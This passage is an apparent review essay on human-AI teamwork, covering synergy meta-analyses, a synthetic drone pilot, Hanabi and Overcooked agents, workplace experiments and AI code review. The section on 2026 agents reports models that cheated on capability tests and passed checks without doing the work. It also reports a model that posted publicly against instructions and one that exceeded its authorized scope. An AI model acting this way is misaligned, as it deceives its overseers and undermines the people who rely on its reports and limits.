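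Evidence of synergy is harder to find, as the review cited by Kargarnovin and colleagues also concluded. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models that interpret both images and text. Physicians who had such a model diagnosed more accurately than those who did not, but the evidence conflicted on how well the models diagnose by themselves. This supports giving physicians current models, though it does not show whether physicians with models diagnose better than the models alone.

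A randomized trial can show whether physicians and AI together outperform the better of the two only if it also scores the AI alone, on the same cases and by the same criteria as the physicians. Even then, "alone" can be misleading, because when a language model diagnoses a written case, someone has already examined the patient and decided which findings to record. A model that beats physicians on written cases has shown that it can interpret those findings, but it would still need someone to gather them. People might contribute more to the result in a trial that started with the patient instead of a written case.

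In one small medical example of synergy, the person and the AI made different contributions. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2021), included in the older meta-analysis, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, rather than accepting or rejecting its assessment. The AI then produced the assessment. Therapists alone were 75% accurate and the AI alone 87%, while the combination reached 93%. Synergy is therefore possible even when the AI is the stronger partner.

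### Failed teams or tests of advice-taking

Skeptics can read the two meta-analyses as evidence against human-AI teams. Organizations form teams because they expect them to outperform their best member. If the AI does better alone, the person makes the result worse, and calling the pair a team hides this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* comes close to this view for tasks with checkable answers. When the AI is already stronger at such a task, adding a person has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

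Defenders of teaming reply that most of these experiments never tested teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the decision. This is the AI assistant type in Hughes and Habli's classification, which they found hardest to call a team. Lou and colleagues draw on older research that distinguishes task-work, which is each member's own job, from team-work, which is whatever helps the members interact and coordinate. A person who reads an AI's answer and clicks "accept" does very little team-work. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, make a similar distinction between pooling independent judgments and working interdependently, with each member adapting to the others. They think people and AI can together achieve more than either could alone.

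The reply has some force because the 2024 meta-analysis included only experiments that scored both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that the person, the AI or both cannot do alone. Members are most interdependent on these tasks, and interdependence is the main criterion for a team. The analysis would have excluded the imagined rescue at Surfside, where the robot cannot shore up a wall and the crew cannot crawl into the gaps.

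But this does not show that real teams do better. If neither partner can do a job alone, a pair that barely manages it passes the synergy test automatically. A more useful comparison would be with the next best arrangement, such as the same crew steering the same robot by joystick. Cui and Yasseri's evidence for hybrid teams includes research in which those teams did better than all-human teams, but this does not show how AI would have done alone. And if accepting or rejecting an AI's advice is not teamwork, as this defense holds, then much of the software that companies sell as a teammate isn't one.

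A more specific reply is that the typical experiment gave people no chance to become good partners. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

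Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Where the AI also explained its answers, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, a larger difference. A person may find an explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and feedback would let her learn which explanations to believe.

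Berger and colleagues say that experiments must vary feedback directly, because none of the 74 studies did. The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features one at a time. In three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

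Since this is a reanalysis of the older experiments, it applies to current systems only by analogy. Learning may also take longer with a better AI. In 30 trials, an AI that is right 80% of the time would make about six mistakes, but one that is right 95% of the time would make only one or two, which is hardly enough for a person to learn a pattern. An employee who uses the same system for months has more time to learn, if someone tells her how her decisions turned out and the developer doesn't change the system in the meantime.

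Designers can also divide the task between the person and the AI instead of asking the person to judge every answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the task had higher augmentation and synergy than the others. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have had other advantages. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In one of them, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, higher than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but lower than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

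Another of the three, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), had more success. They trained an AI to classify images and also to estimate how well a person would classify each one. The AI classified the images on which it was estimated to do better than the person, and sent the rest to the person. Together, the person and the AI were 84% accurate, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This approach avoids the problem the doctor faced with the X-rays, because the person no longer has to work out when to overrule an AI that is usually right.

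Berger and colleagues add that synergy is well documented when software statistically combines independent judgments from people and AI, for example by giving more weight to whichever is more confident about a case. Neither that method nor Hemmer and colleagues' requires the person and the AI to communicate, share an understanding of the task or adapt to each other. The most reliable ways of outperforming the better partner therefore involve very little of what defenders mean by teamwork. Whether richer coordination would add anything depends on how well AI systems can coordinate with people.

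## Whether AI systems coordinate with people on shared tasks

Researchers can use tasks that neither a person nor an AI can finish alone to compare how teams perform with different partners in the same role. These tasks also test Klein and colleagues' requirements for joint activity, because the whole team loses points when one member is unpredictable or loses track of what the others know.

### An AI pilot in a three-member crew

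In the best-known experiment of this kind, an AI pilot joined two people in a simulated drone crew. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer told the others when she had a good picture. They communicated only by text chat. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared ten crews that had the AI as pilot, ten that had a novice like the other two members, and ten that had an experimenter who knew the task well.

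*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) evidently describes the same experiment, with detailed figures. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the AI pilot with ACT-R, a system for modeling human thought in software, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
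|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with an AI pilot did about as well overall as crews of three novices, with no statistically significant difference in team scores. But they were less efficient at each target and did not improve in the same way. The AI pilot's score fell between the first mission and the fourth, while the novice pilots' scores rose.

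The AI pilot was much better at flying than at working with people. In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two roles, its average score was 889, higher than the expert pilots scored with human partners. With people, it averaged 608. Some of this drop may have come from technical faults, which stopped the AI from responding to its crew in four missions. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices' did.

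The AI's main weakness as a partner was that it rarely volunteered information. Experienced crews learn to send information before anyone asks for it, and to request it less often. Cooke and colleagues call these pushing and pulling. Crews with the AI gave fewer status updates and repeated more requests. Members of all-human crews asked about each other's status less often as the missions went on, presumably because they had learned what to expect, but this decline did not occur in crews with the AI. The researchers later concluded that the AI pilot could identify its own needs but did not recognize its partners' needs in time.

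Crews with the AI asked about each other's status an average of 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 times for the novice crews, and still asked slightly less often in the last. They seem to have communicated less in general, and to have had to repeat themselves more when they did.

People also had to adapt their language to the machine. The researchers gave the navigator and photographer message templates and told them to avoid abbreviations and misspellings. The navigator had to send everything about a target in one message, because the AI could lose track if the photographer wrote in between. For example, if the photographer asked for a higher altitude at the current target just after the navigator had named the next one, the AI might apply the request to the wrong target. The crew had to do extra work to prevent such failures of common ground, whereas Klein and colleagues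 had called for agents that fit people's needs.

Some of the difference between crews may have come from what people believed about their partner. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave every crew a human pilot but told half the crews that the pilot was a synthetic agent. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, which the researchers interpreted as a greater need for control, but they also liked the pilot more and reported less workload in later missions. In later analyses, they also planned less and handled targets less efficiently than the other crews.

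The expert pilots followed a script of questions and prompts that got information to the right person at the right time. Their crews' odds of overcoming an unexpected event, such as a new target appearing mid-mission, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with the AI. A machine could follow much of the same script, so the AI's failure to offer information without being asked looks like a design gap that engineers could fix. Cooke and colleagues suggest that a better synthetic teammate could also train people to coordinate.

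In follow-up experiments, a trained person imitated the AI pilot, which let the researchers study human partners without waiting for better software. As crews gained experience, they sent more information without being asked. They also became better at dealing with faults in their displays, but worse at dealing with failures of the "AI" itself. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, also found that low-performing teams trusted the agent less than the others did. Low trust might have hurt these teams' performance, or people may have lost trust in the agent because the team was doing badly.

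### Why agents trained together confuse people

The AI pilot followed rules that people had written. Many later agents learned to cooperate through self-play, in which an AI practices with copies of itself and keeps whatever improves the score. This method has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but it works much less well when the AI's partner is a person.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to explain why an AI that assumes perfect play can gain from an opponent's mistakes but lose from a partner's. In the competitive game, the AI assumes its opponent will play well and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes its partner will play well and chooses a move that could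 earn the pair 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, the pair gets 1, the worst possible result.

A partner can also disrupt a plan without making a mistake, because cooperation often depends on arbitrary conventions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Suppose two players face five such choices, each with two equally good options. Agents that train together will settle on the same options. If two agents train separately and each option is equally likely, they will agree on all five choices only one time in 32. More self-play does not solve this, because the human convention earns the same score as any other.

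The cooperative card game Hanabi illustrates the problem. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the other's hand but not her own. They try to build five piles, one of each color, in order from 1 to 5, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about color or number. A good player therefore has to work out why her partner gave a particular hint. Some agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Carroll and colleagues note that no person would immediately understand this convention.

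Such conventions did not work with other AI agents either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero, out of a maximum of 25, when they played together. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for many agents, four of which appear below.

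| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an added training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The three learning agents were nearly perfect with copies of themselves, so those scores could not predict how they would do with people. Intentional AI did much worse with a copy of itself but did better with people than one of the learning agents. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from different experiments with different partners and cards. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi platform.

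Other-Play was an attempt to stop agents from inventing private conventions. During training, it randomly relabels features that the rules treat alike, such as the colors. An agent then cannot learn that "red" means "play your newest card", because its partner may see the hint as "blue". This greatly improved play between separately trained agents. But Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes the partner was trained the same way, and that some of its agents still used color hints to tell a partner to discard a particular card.

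Carroll and colleagues trained an AI agent to play with a model of how people play. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it as many times as they can. They recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a simple program to imitate them, and then trained the agent to cook with that program. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with either this agent or one of two others that had learned only from other AI agents.

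The agent trained with the imitation program scored significantly higher overall than both of the others. It was clearly better in three of the kitchens and about as good as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with this agent did better than two people together.

The other agents' failures resemble failures of joint activity. In one kitchen, an agent that had learned to use only the top pot stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, agents acted as if everyone would walk around the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitation program could use either pot, and it sometimes led and sometimes followed. In Klein and colleagues' terms, it was better at predicting its partner and easier to redirect.

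The difference between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt, whereas the imitation program could not. For example, players worked out which route an inflexible agent would take to deliver its soup and kept out of the way. A team's score can therefore fail to show that the agent is a bad partner if the person does all the adapting.

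In one kitchen, neither cook could serve a dish alone, which made coordination especially important. The imitation program modeled people very poorly there, worse than in any other kitchen, and the agent trained with it did less well. Training with a model of human behavior evidently helps only if the model is reasonably good.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their agent had done better simply because training with an erratic partner had taught it to handle more situations. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population of AI agents should also have made an agent more robust, yet it had not solved the problem. But they allowed that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later work supports this.

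### Good scores with an unpopular partner

Siu and colleagues studied both how well people scored with AI partners and what they thought of those partners. They asked 29 adults to play three games of Hanabi with Other-Play and three with SmartBot. SmartBot follows written rules and, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), uses common human conventions. Participants did not know which agent they had, and the researchers varied the order.

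The agents' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, thought it understood them better, and even considered it the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner, and some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one person said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

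Three participants scored 24, one point short of perfect, in at least one game with Other-Play. Over three games with each agent, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave the strongest possible rating in favor of SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated themselves as experts gave Other-Play lower marks than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. Novices have fewer expectations for the agent to violate. Experts' dissatisfaction is a problem for organizations because the first people to use an AI system at work are often experts in the task.

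The experiment had only 29 participants, so it could have missed a real difference in scores, and the researchers did not give each agent the same cards. The later, much larger study gives better evidence that scores and preferences are separate. It found that the team's score predicted people's preferences less well than several measures of the agents' behavior, including how varied their actions were and how well they played with other AI agents.

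People may dislike a partner that helps them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on choosing ingredients, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong advice. An organization that chose AI partners by popularity alone might choose one that was pleasant and predictable but less useful. But popularity matters more when team members depend on each other. A Hanabi player who has stopped thinking about her AI partner's hints is no longer coordinating with it, and even if they score well, they may be relying on habits that would fail in a less orderly task.

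Researchers have since begun to measure cooperation separately from results. For *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learning agent. The games helped the researchers develop a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems. Because everyone played with all three kinds of partner, the researchers could compare each person's experience of a human partner with their experience of an AI, which Siu and colleagues could not do.

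### What later training methods fixed

The agents in these experiments are now outdated, and later methods solved part of the problem. One of them, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with many different partners that each learned by playing with copies of themselves, and with earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. These partners do not all share the same conventions, so the agent cannot rely on just one.

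Fictitious co-play makes an agent more tolerant of mistakes, but not necessarily of different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with tomatoes as well as onions. A person who dislikes onions may decide to cook only tomato soup, which is a good plan. An agent trained with fictitious co-play ignored this and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and style, but all had tried to maximize the same score. The researchers' solution was to train agents with partners that had different hidden preferences.

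*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes another method, which deliberately looks for different conventions. Its agent, CoMeDi, learned to work with partners who used several incompatible ones. In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents with which people scored higher than they did with an expert human partner. The researchers found that people followed a variety of conventions, and attributed CoMeDi's success partly to its having learned several.

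This is good evidence that AI agents can overcome the failures Carroll and colleagues found, but it comes from one small kitchen, and the advantage over the expert partner was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In a game, both partners also know exactly what counts as success. At work, a person often has to explain what she wants, and may change her mind after seeing a draft.

### Language-model agents in a shared workspace

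Language models start with a large advantage over self-play agents because they have learned many human conventions from text that people have written, and a partner can explain any others in a sentence. The navigator in the drone crew would no longer need a template, because a current model could easily understand her abbreviations and keep her message about the next target separate from the photographer's request about the current one.

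To coordinate with a person, an agent has to understand messages and also decide when to ask a question, when to volunteer information and when to leave its partner's work alone. Collaborative Gym, a system that Yijia Shao and colleagues introduced in late 2024, tests this by letting a person and a language-model agent work in a shared space on a travel plan, a data analysis or a review of related research. They do not have to take turns, so the agent has to judge when to act and when to send a message.

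Real users preferred the results of working with an agent to those of an agent working alone in 86% of cases for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related research. This order makes sense because a traveler knows her budget and how early she is willing to get up, which an agent working alone has to guess, but she has less private knowledge to add to a review of published papers. Even agents that were mediocre partners could therefore gain a lot from a person correcting their assumptions.

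These win rates count only the sessions that produced a finished result, so they make collaboration look more reliable than it was. People may also prefer a plan they helped to make. The comparison was only with the AI working alone, so the rates do not show whether the team did better than people would have done without the agent, which synergy also requires. They do show that people judged the results to be worse when the AI worked without them, whereas the X-ray example suggests the opposite for tasks with one checkable answer.

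Shao and colleagues also found frequent failures of communication and situational awareness, like those in the drone crew. If an agent starts rewriting an itinerary without telling its partner, she may spend ten minutes improving a version it has already replaced. It may also miss that she has removed a city from the trip and book a hotel there. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the failure rates would probably be different today.

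More recent evidence suggests some of the difficulty remains. The leading models in Wu and colleagues' 2026 tests did much worse when a teammate caused a problem, and the people in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* were unsure how much to trust their agent. Neither study tested whether agents would work better with people after months together, as human colleagues usually do.

### The agents of 2026 as partners

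AI agents can now work alone for hours, which makes predictability and directability more important to the people working with them. A person can check the result of a one-minute task and ask again, but when a task takes all afternoon, she may plan her own work around a result she has not seen. A misunderstanding at the start can also waste several hours instead of one minute.

METR's June 2026 post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised a problem with predictability. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported that the model cheated, and it did not consider its own estimates robust. Cheating on a test doesn't show how a model will behave with a colleague, but an agent that passes a check without doing the work is hard to plan around, because its partner will believe the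 job is finished. This failure is harder for a partner to notice than one caused by a self-play agent's strange convention.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable an agent is, and therefore which jobs a crew chief can safely give it.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a failure of directability in "Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models". One of its models was evidently able to do its task, but it posted something publicly against a person's instructions. To be directable, an agent must not only understand an instruction but also keep following it while pursuing its goal, even when ignoring it would be more convenient.

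One incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI appears to have found a more general problem in a later model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. An agent that exceeds its authority can be very useful to someone who wanted the extra work done, but dangerous to everyone else. It also makes its teammates' plans unreliable, because they cannot assume that it will leave their part of the job alone. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back suggests that the company did not think greater capability made up for this problem.

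These cases weaken the idea that a better agent is automatically a better partner. An older example comes from Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five compete. Stowers and colleagues write that OpenAI's agents for the game did worse with human partners than with each other. Carroll and colleagues, whom they cite, say that mixed teams performed well, but that this may have come from the agents' individual skill rather than coordination. Both could be true, because an agent can be so good at its own part that the team wins even though the agent coordinates badly. The wins would not reveal the poor coordination.

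Greater capability has removed some obstacles, especially in language, and an agent that can complete more of its own job interrupts its partner less. The evidence doesn't show that agents have improved as much at noticing what a partner needs, or at keeping to agreed limits, as they have at working alone. To test this, researchers could compare successive models in the same crew with the same kinds of people, and also measure how well each model did with simple software in the other roles. If scores rose with software but not with people, that would suggest the models had improved at their own role without getting better at working with people.

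Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This is strong evidence that the agents still depended on people, particularly as it leaves out the tasks that failed. It is weaker evidence of teamwork, because "intervention" can mean very different things. An agent that recognized it was stuck and asked a researcher a question she could answer was doing what the Basic Compact requires. But if the researcher happened to notice that the agent had spent two hours on the wrong problem, she was supervising it, and the task succeeded because she was paying attention.

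## What happens when AI joins working teams

Companies usually give AI to people who already have colleagues. The AI may change how much each person produces and how much they need one another. An experiment in which everyone works with an AI cannot detect the second change. The most useful studies compare an AI partner with a human one, or follow a whole company for months.

### One colleague or one AI

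*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop developing a new product, package or sales idea for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned 154 people to work alone without AI and 155 to work alone with it. The rest worked in pairs, with 115 pairs working without AI and 126 with it. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, as the company's early product teams usually do. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, and participants assigned to it had an hour of training before using it.

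Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. In the table, the figures for quality and emotions are differences, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 | +0.14 |
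| Person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

A person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Giving AI to a pair raised average quality by about 0.15, which was not statistically significant, and working with a colleague barely improved quality for people who already had AI. Pairs with AI wrote the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) and over individuals with AI (p = 0.06) could be due to chance.

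An earlier version of the study also reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. The journal article does not include this result.

The experts may have rated proposals written with AI more highly partly because they were more than twice as long. The researchers found no link between length and quality among people without AI, but those proposals averaged only about 400 words, so this is weak evidence about how experts judge fluent proposals of nearly 900 words. There is better evidence from earlier in the task, when everyone wrote down five short ideas before developing one, and the ideas were already better with AI.

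AI also made people's professional background matter less. When they worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained almost nothing from working in pairs with each other (0.02 standard deviations), but gained 0.32 from working alone with AI. This could be useful at a company like Procter & Gamble, where executives had complained that the two departments struggled to find time to meet. The result does not show that anyone learned the other department's skills, because AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals.

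The effect on emotions is harder to interpret. People with AI reported a greater increase in enthusiasm, energy and excitement over the course of the task, and less anxiety and frustration. But the participants had signed up for a company program to learn about generative AI, and only some of them got to use it for this task. Part of the excitement among those who did may have come from getting that chance.

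### Teammate or replacement

*The Cybernetic Teammate* argues that the AI performed some of the functions of a human colleague. The experiment supports this claim as far as results go. It is weaker evidence that the AI behaved like a teammate, because it compared what people produced with a colleague to what they produced with an AI, and a colleague and an AI could help in very different ways.

The researchers roughly estimate how much of the benefit came from AI replacing a colleague. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations and the work of pairs by 0.15. They attribute about 40% of the individual gain (0.15 of the 0.37) to help with parts of the job unrelated to collaboration, and the other 60% to the AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. They call this estimate indicative, and the same numbers have a simpler explanation. A proposal that is already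 good may be harder to improve, so a second source of help, of any kind, would add less than the first.

Human colleagues seemed better than AI at helping people choose among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas to develop about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI and the 20% expected from choosing at random. The researchers suggest that colleagues object to weak ideas, whereas the AI tends to approve of whatever it is shown. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

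Judged by interdependence, the human pairs were the clearest teams in this experiment. Its main finding, that a person with AI could manage without a team, is about better individual work. The finding also does not establish synergy, because the researchers did not score proposals that the AI wrote alone.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI a role much closer to a colleague's. They built an online workspace where two partners could chat, edit the same advertisement and choose or generate pictures for it. An agent based on GPT-4o could do everything a human partner could, except submit the finished ad. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so it could act without being asked.

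In an October 2024 experiment, 2,234 people each spent 40 minutes making ads for a think tank's annual report. Of these, 1,258 worked with the AI agent and the rest worked with another person. They could win a prize for producing many good ads. The researchers did not tell them what kind of partner they had, but almost 95% of those working with the agent realized it was an AI.

People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner, or about 5.8 compared with 3.8, based on the published totals. A human pair therefore made about 7.7 ads, a third more than a person and an AI. An employer who has to pay both people will care more about output per person, while one who needs the most ads from a single team will care more about output per team.

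Even the first comparison may overstate the AI's contribution. Two people working together had to share one ad and both confirm it before submitting it, while a person working with the agent could submit at any time. Two people working separately might also have made more ads than a pair. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they had no group of people working alone, so they cannot say how much the agent contributed.

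A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. They scored the text of ads made with AI about 0.32 points higher, and the images about 0.14 points lower. The text of these ads was also more alike, which could be a problem for a company that wants several different ideas to choose from. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they appeared almost five million times, the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and how long readers spent on the report.

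The experiment is more informative about how people worked. Those with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner, but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were social. They might ask the agent for a picture of someone at a desk, while people with a human partner apologized for getting coffee or discussed whether green would look better than blue. The researchers describe coordination with the agent as "more directive than mutual".

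The work was interdependent in a limited sense, since both partners changed the same ad and responded to each other's work. But the person mostly gave instructions and the agent mostly carried them out, as in supervisory control.

Ju and Aral also claim that talking about the task made human-AI teams more productive. They randomized people's partners but not how people talked, so this is only a correlation, and a very small one for the number of ads. Among people with AI partners, the sum of their coefficients predicts that someone who wrote only about the task would make about half an ad more than someone who never did. In human pairs, the same difference was associated with about four fewer ads per person, and more social conversation was associated with more ads. Friendly talk may help two people coordinate, or pairs who are already working well may chat more. Either way, a manager would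 be wrong to tell human colleagues to talk to each other as they talk to AI just because that is efficient with AI.

### When an automated player replaces a person

By contrast, teams in the Nintendo experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues did worse with an automated player, even though it was better at the game than people. Adding the automated player also led to more coordination failures, and the harm was greatest in the short term and in teams with low or medium skill. According to an abstract of an earlier version, published by Innovation Growth Lab, automation also reduced trust within the team and individual effort, as the commitment argument would predict.

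According to the Harvard Business Review's account of what appears to be the same experiment, the teams recovered within about six rounds. Six rounds of a video game are enough to show that an AI's arrival can disrupt a team, but too few to show whether people would come to trust the machine or try harder again after a few months. The researchers also added new human players to some of the teams, a comparison managers need to tell the effect of a machine from that of any newcomer.

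The Procter & Gamble results probably differ from those of the other two experiments more because of the task than because of the AI. A Procter & Gamble employee could ignore a bad suggestion or paste in a good one, so the quality of the AI's work affected hers more or less directly. In a team game, each player has to anticipate where the other will go and when. The automated player's skill was of little use until its partner had learned to predict its moves. Similarly, the AI pilot in the drone experiment flew much better with simple software than with people.

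The game is therefore the most informative of the three experiments about interdependent teamwork, though its automated player is the least like current AI. A language-model agent could at least tell its partner what it was about to do. The two experiments with favorable results used more capable AI but gave people an easier kind of partnership.

### Twice the code, with the same eyes to check it

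Software companies can study teams for much longer because their systems record much of what programmers do. A programmer usually proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the product. These reviews catch mistakes and teach colleagues about each other's work. Companies can therefore count pull requests to measure individual output and use the reviews to see how much attention colleagues give one another.

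*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on how much AI its developers could use, so the results probably show what is possible in favorable conditions.

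By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because other things at the company had also changed, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after she started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. In their preferred model, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use typical of April 2026.

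The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also checked whether developers had met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

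The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review, and about 1.7 times as many had a written comment from a person. Reviewers as a group had therefore not cut back on feedback, but they were spreading it over much more code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

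Reviewers gave the AI's code some scrutiny, and even an approval without comment can follow a careful reading. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as written by AI received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. But He and colleagues warn that this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

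The doubling of output is mainly evidence that individuals worked faster. The change in reviewing is about teamwork, because AI took over part of a job that colleagues used to do for each other. Unlike the Procter & Gamble chat tool, an AI reviewer has a place in the team's routine. However, the percentages measure only how often AI reviewed code, not whether its comments were useful.

Open-source projects, where volunteers and companies maintain code in public, show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of these without recording it. Agents wrote 72% of the comments on the pull requests that did have a recorded review.

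*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. When contributors did not own the code they were changing, their AI-assisted pull requests were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of a project's core members. Among pull requests written without AI, these contributors waited longer. It is unclear why the pattern reverses with AI. They may have used it for small, safe changes, or polished code may have made reviewers less cautious about people they did not know.

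More code also does not necessarily mean more finished software. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools make software developers substantially more productive, but that the gains do not always carry through to final outcomes. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and persuade people to use the result. A faster programmer cannot speed up all of these jobs alone because they depend on several people.

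### Skill, trust and help among colleagues

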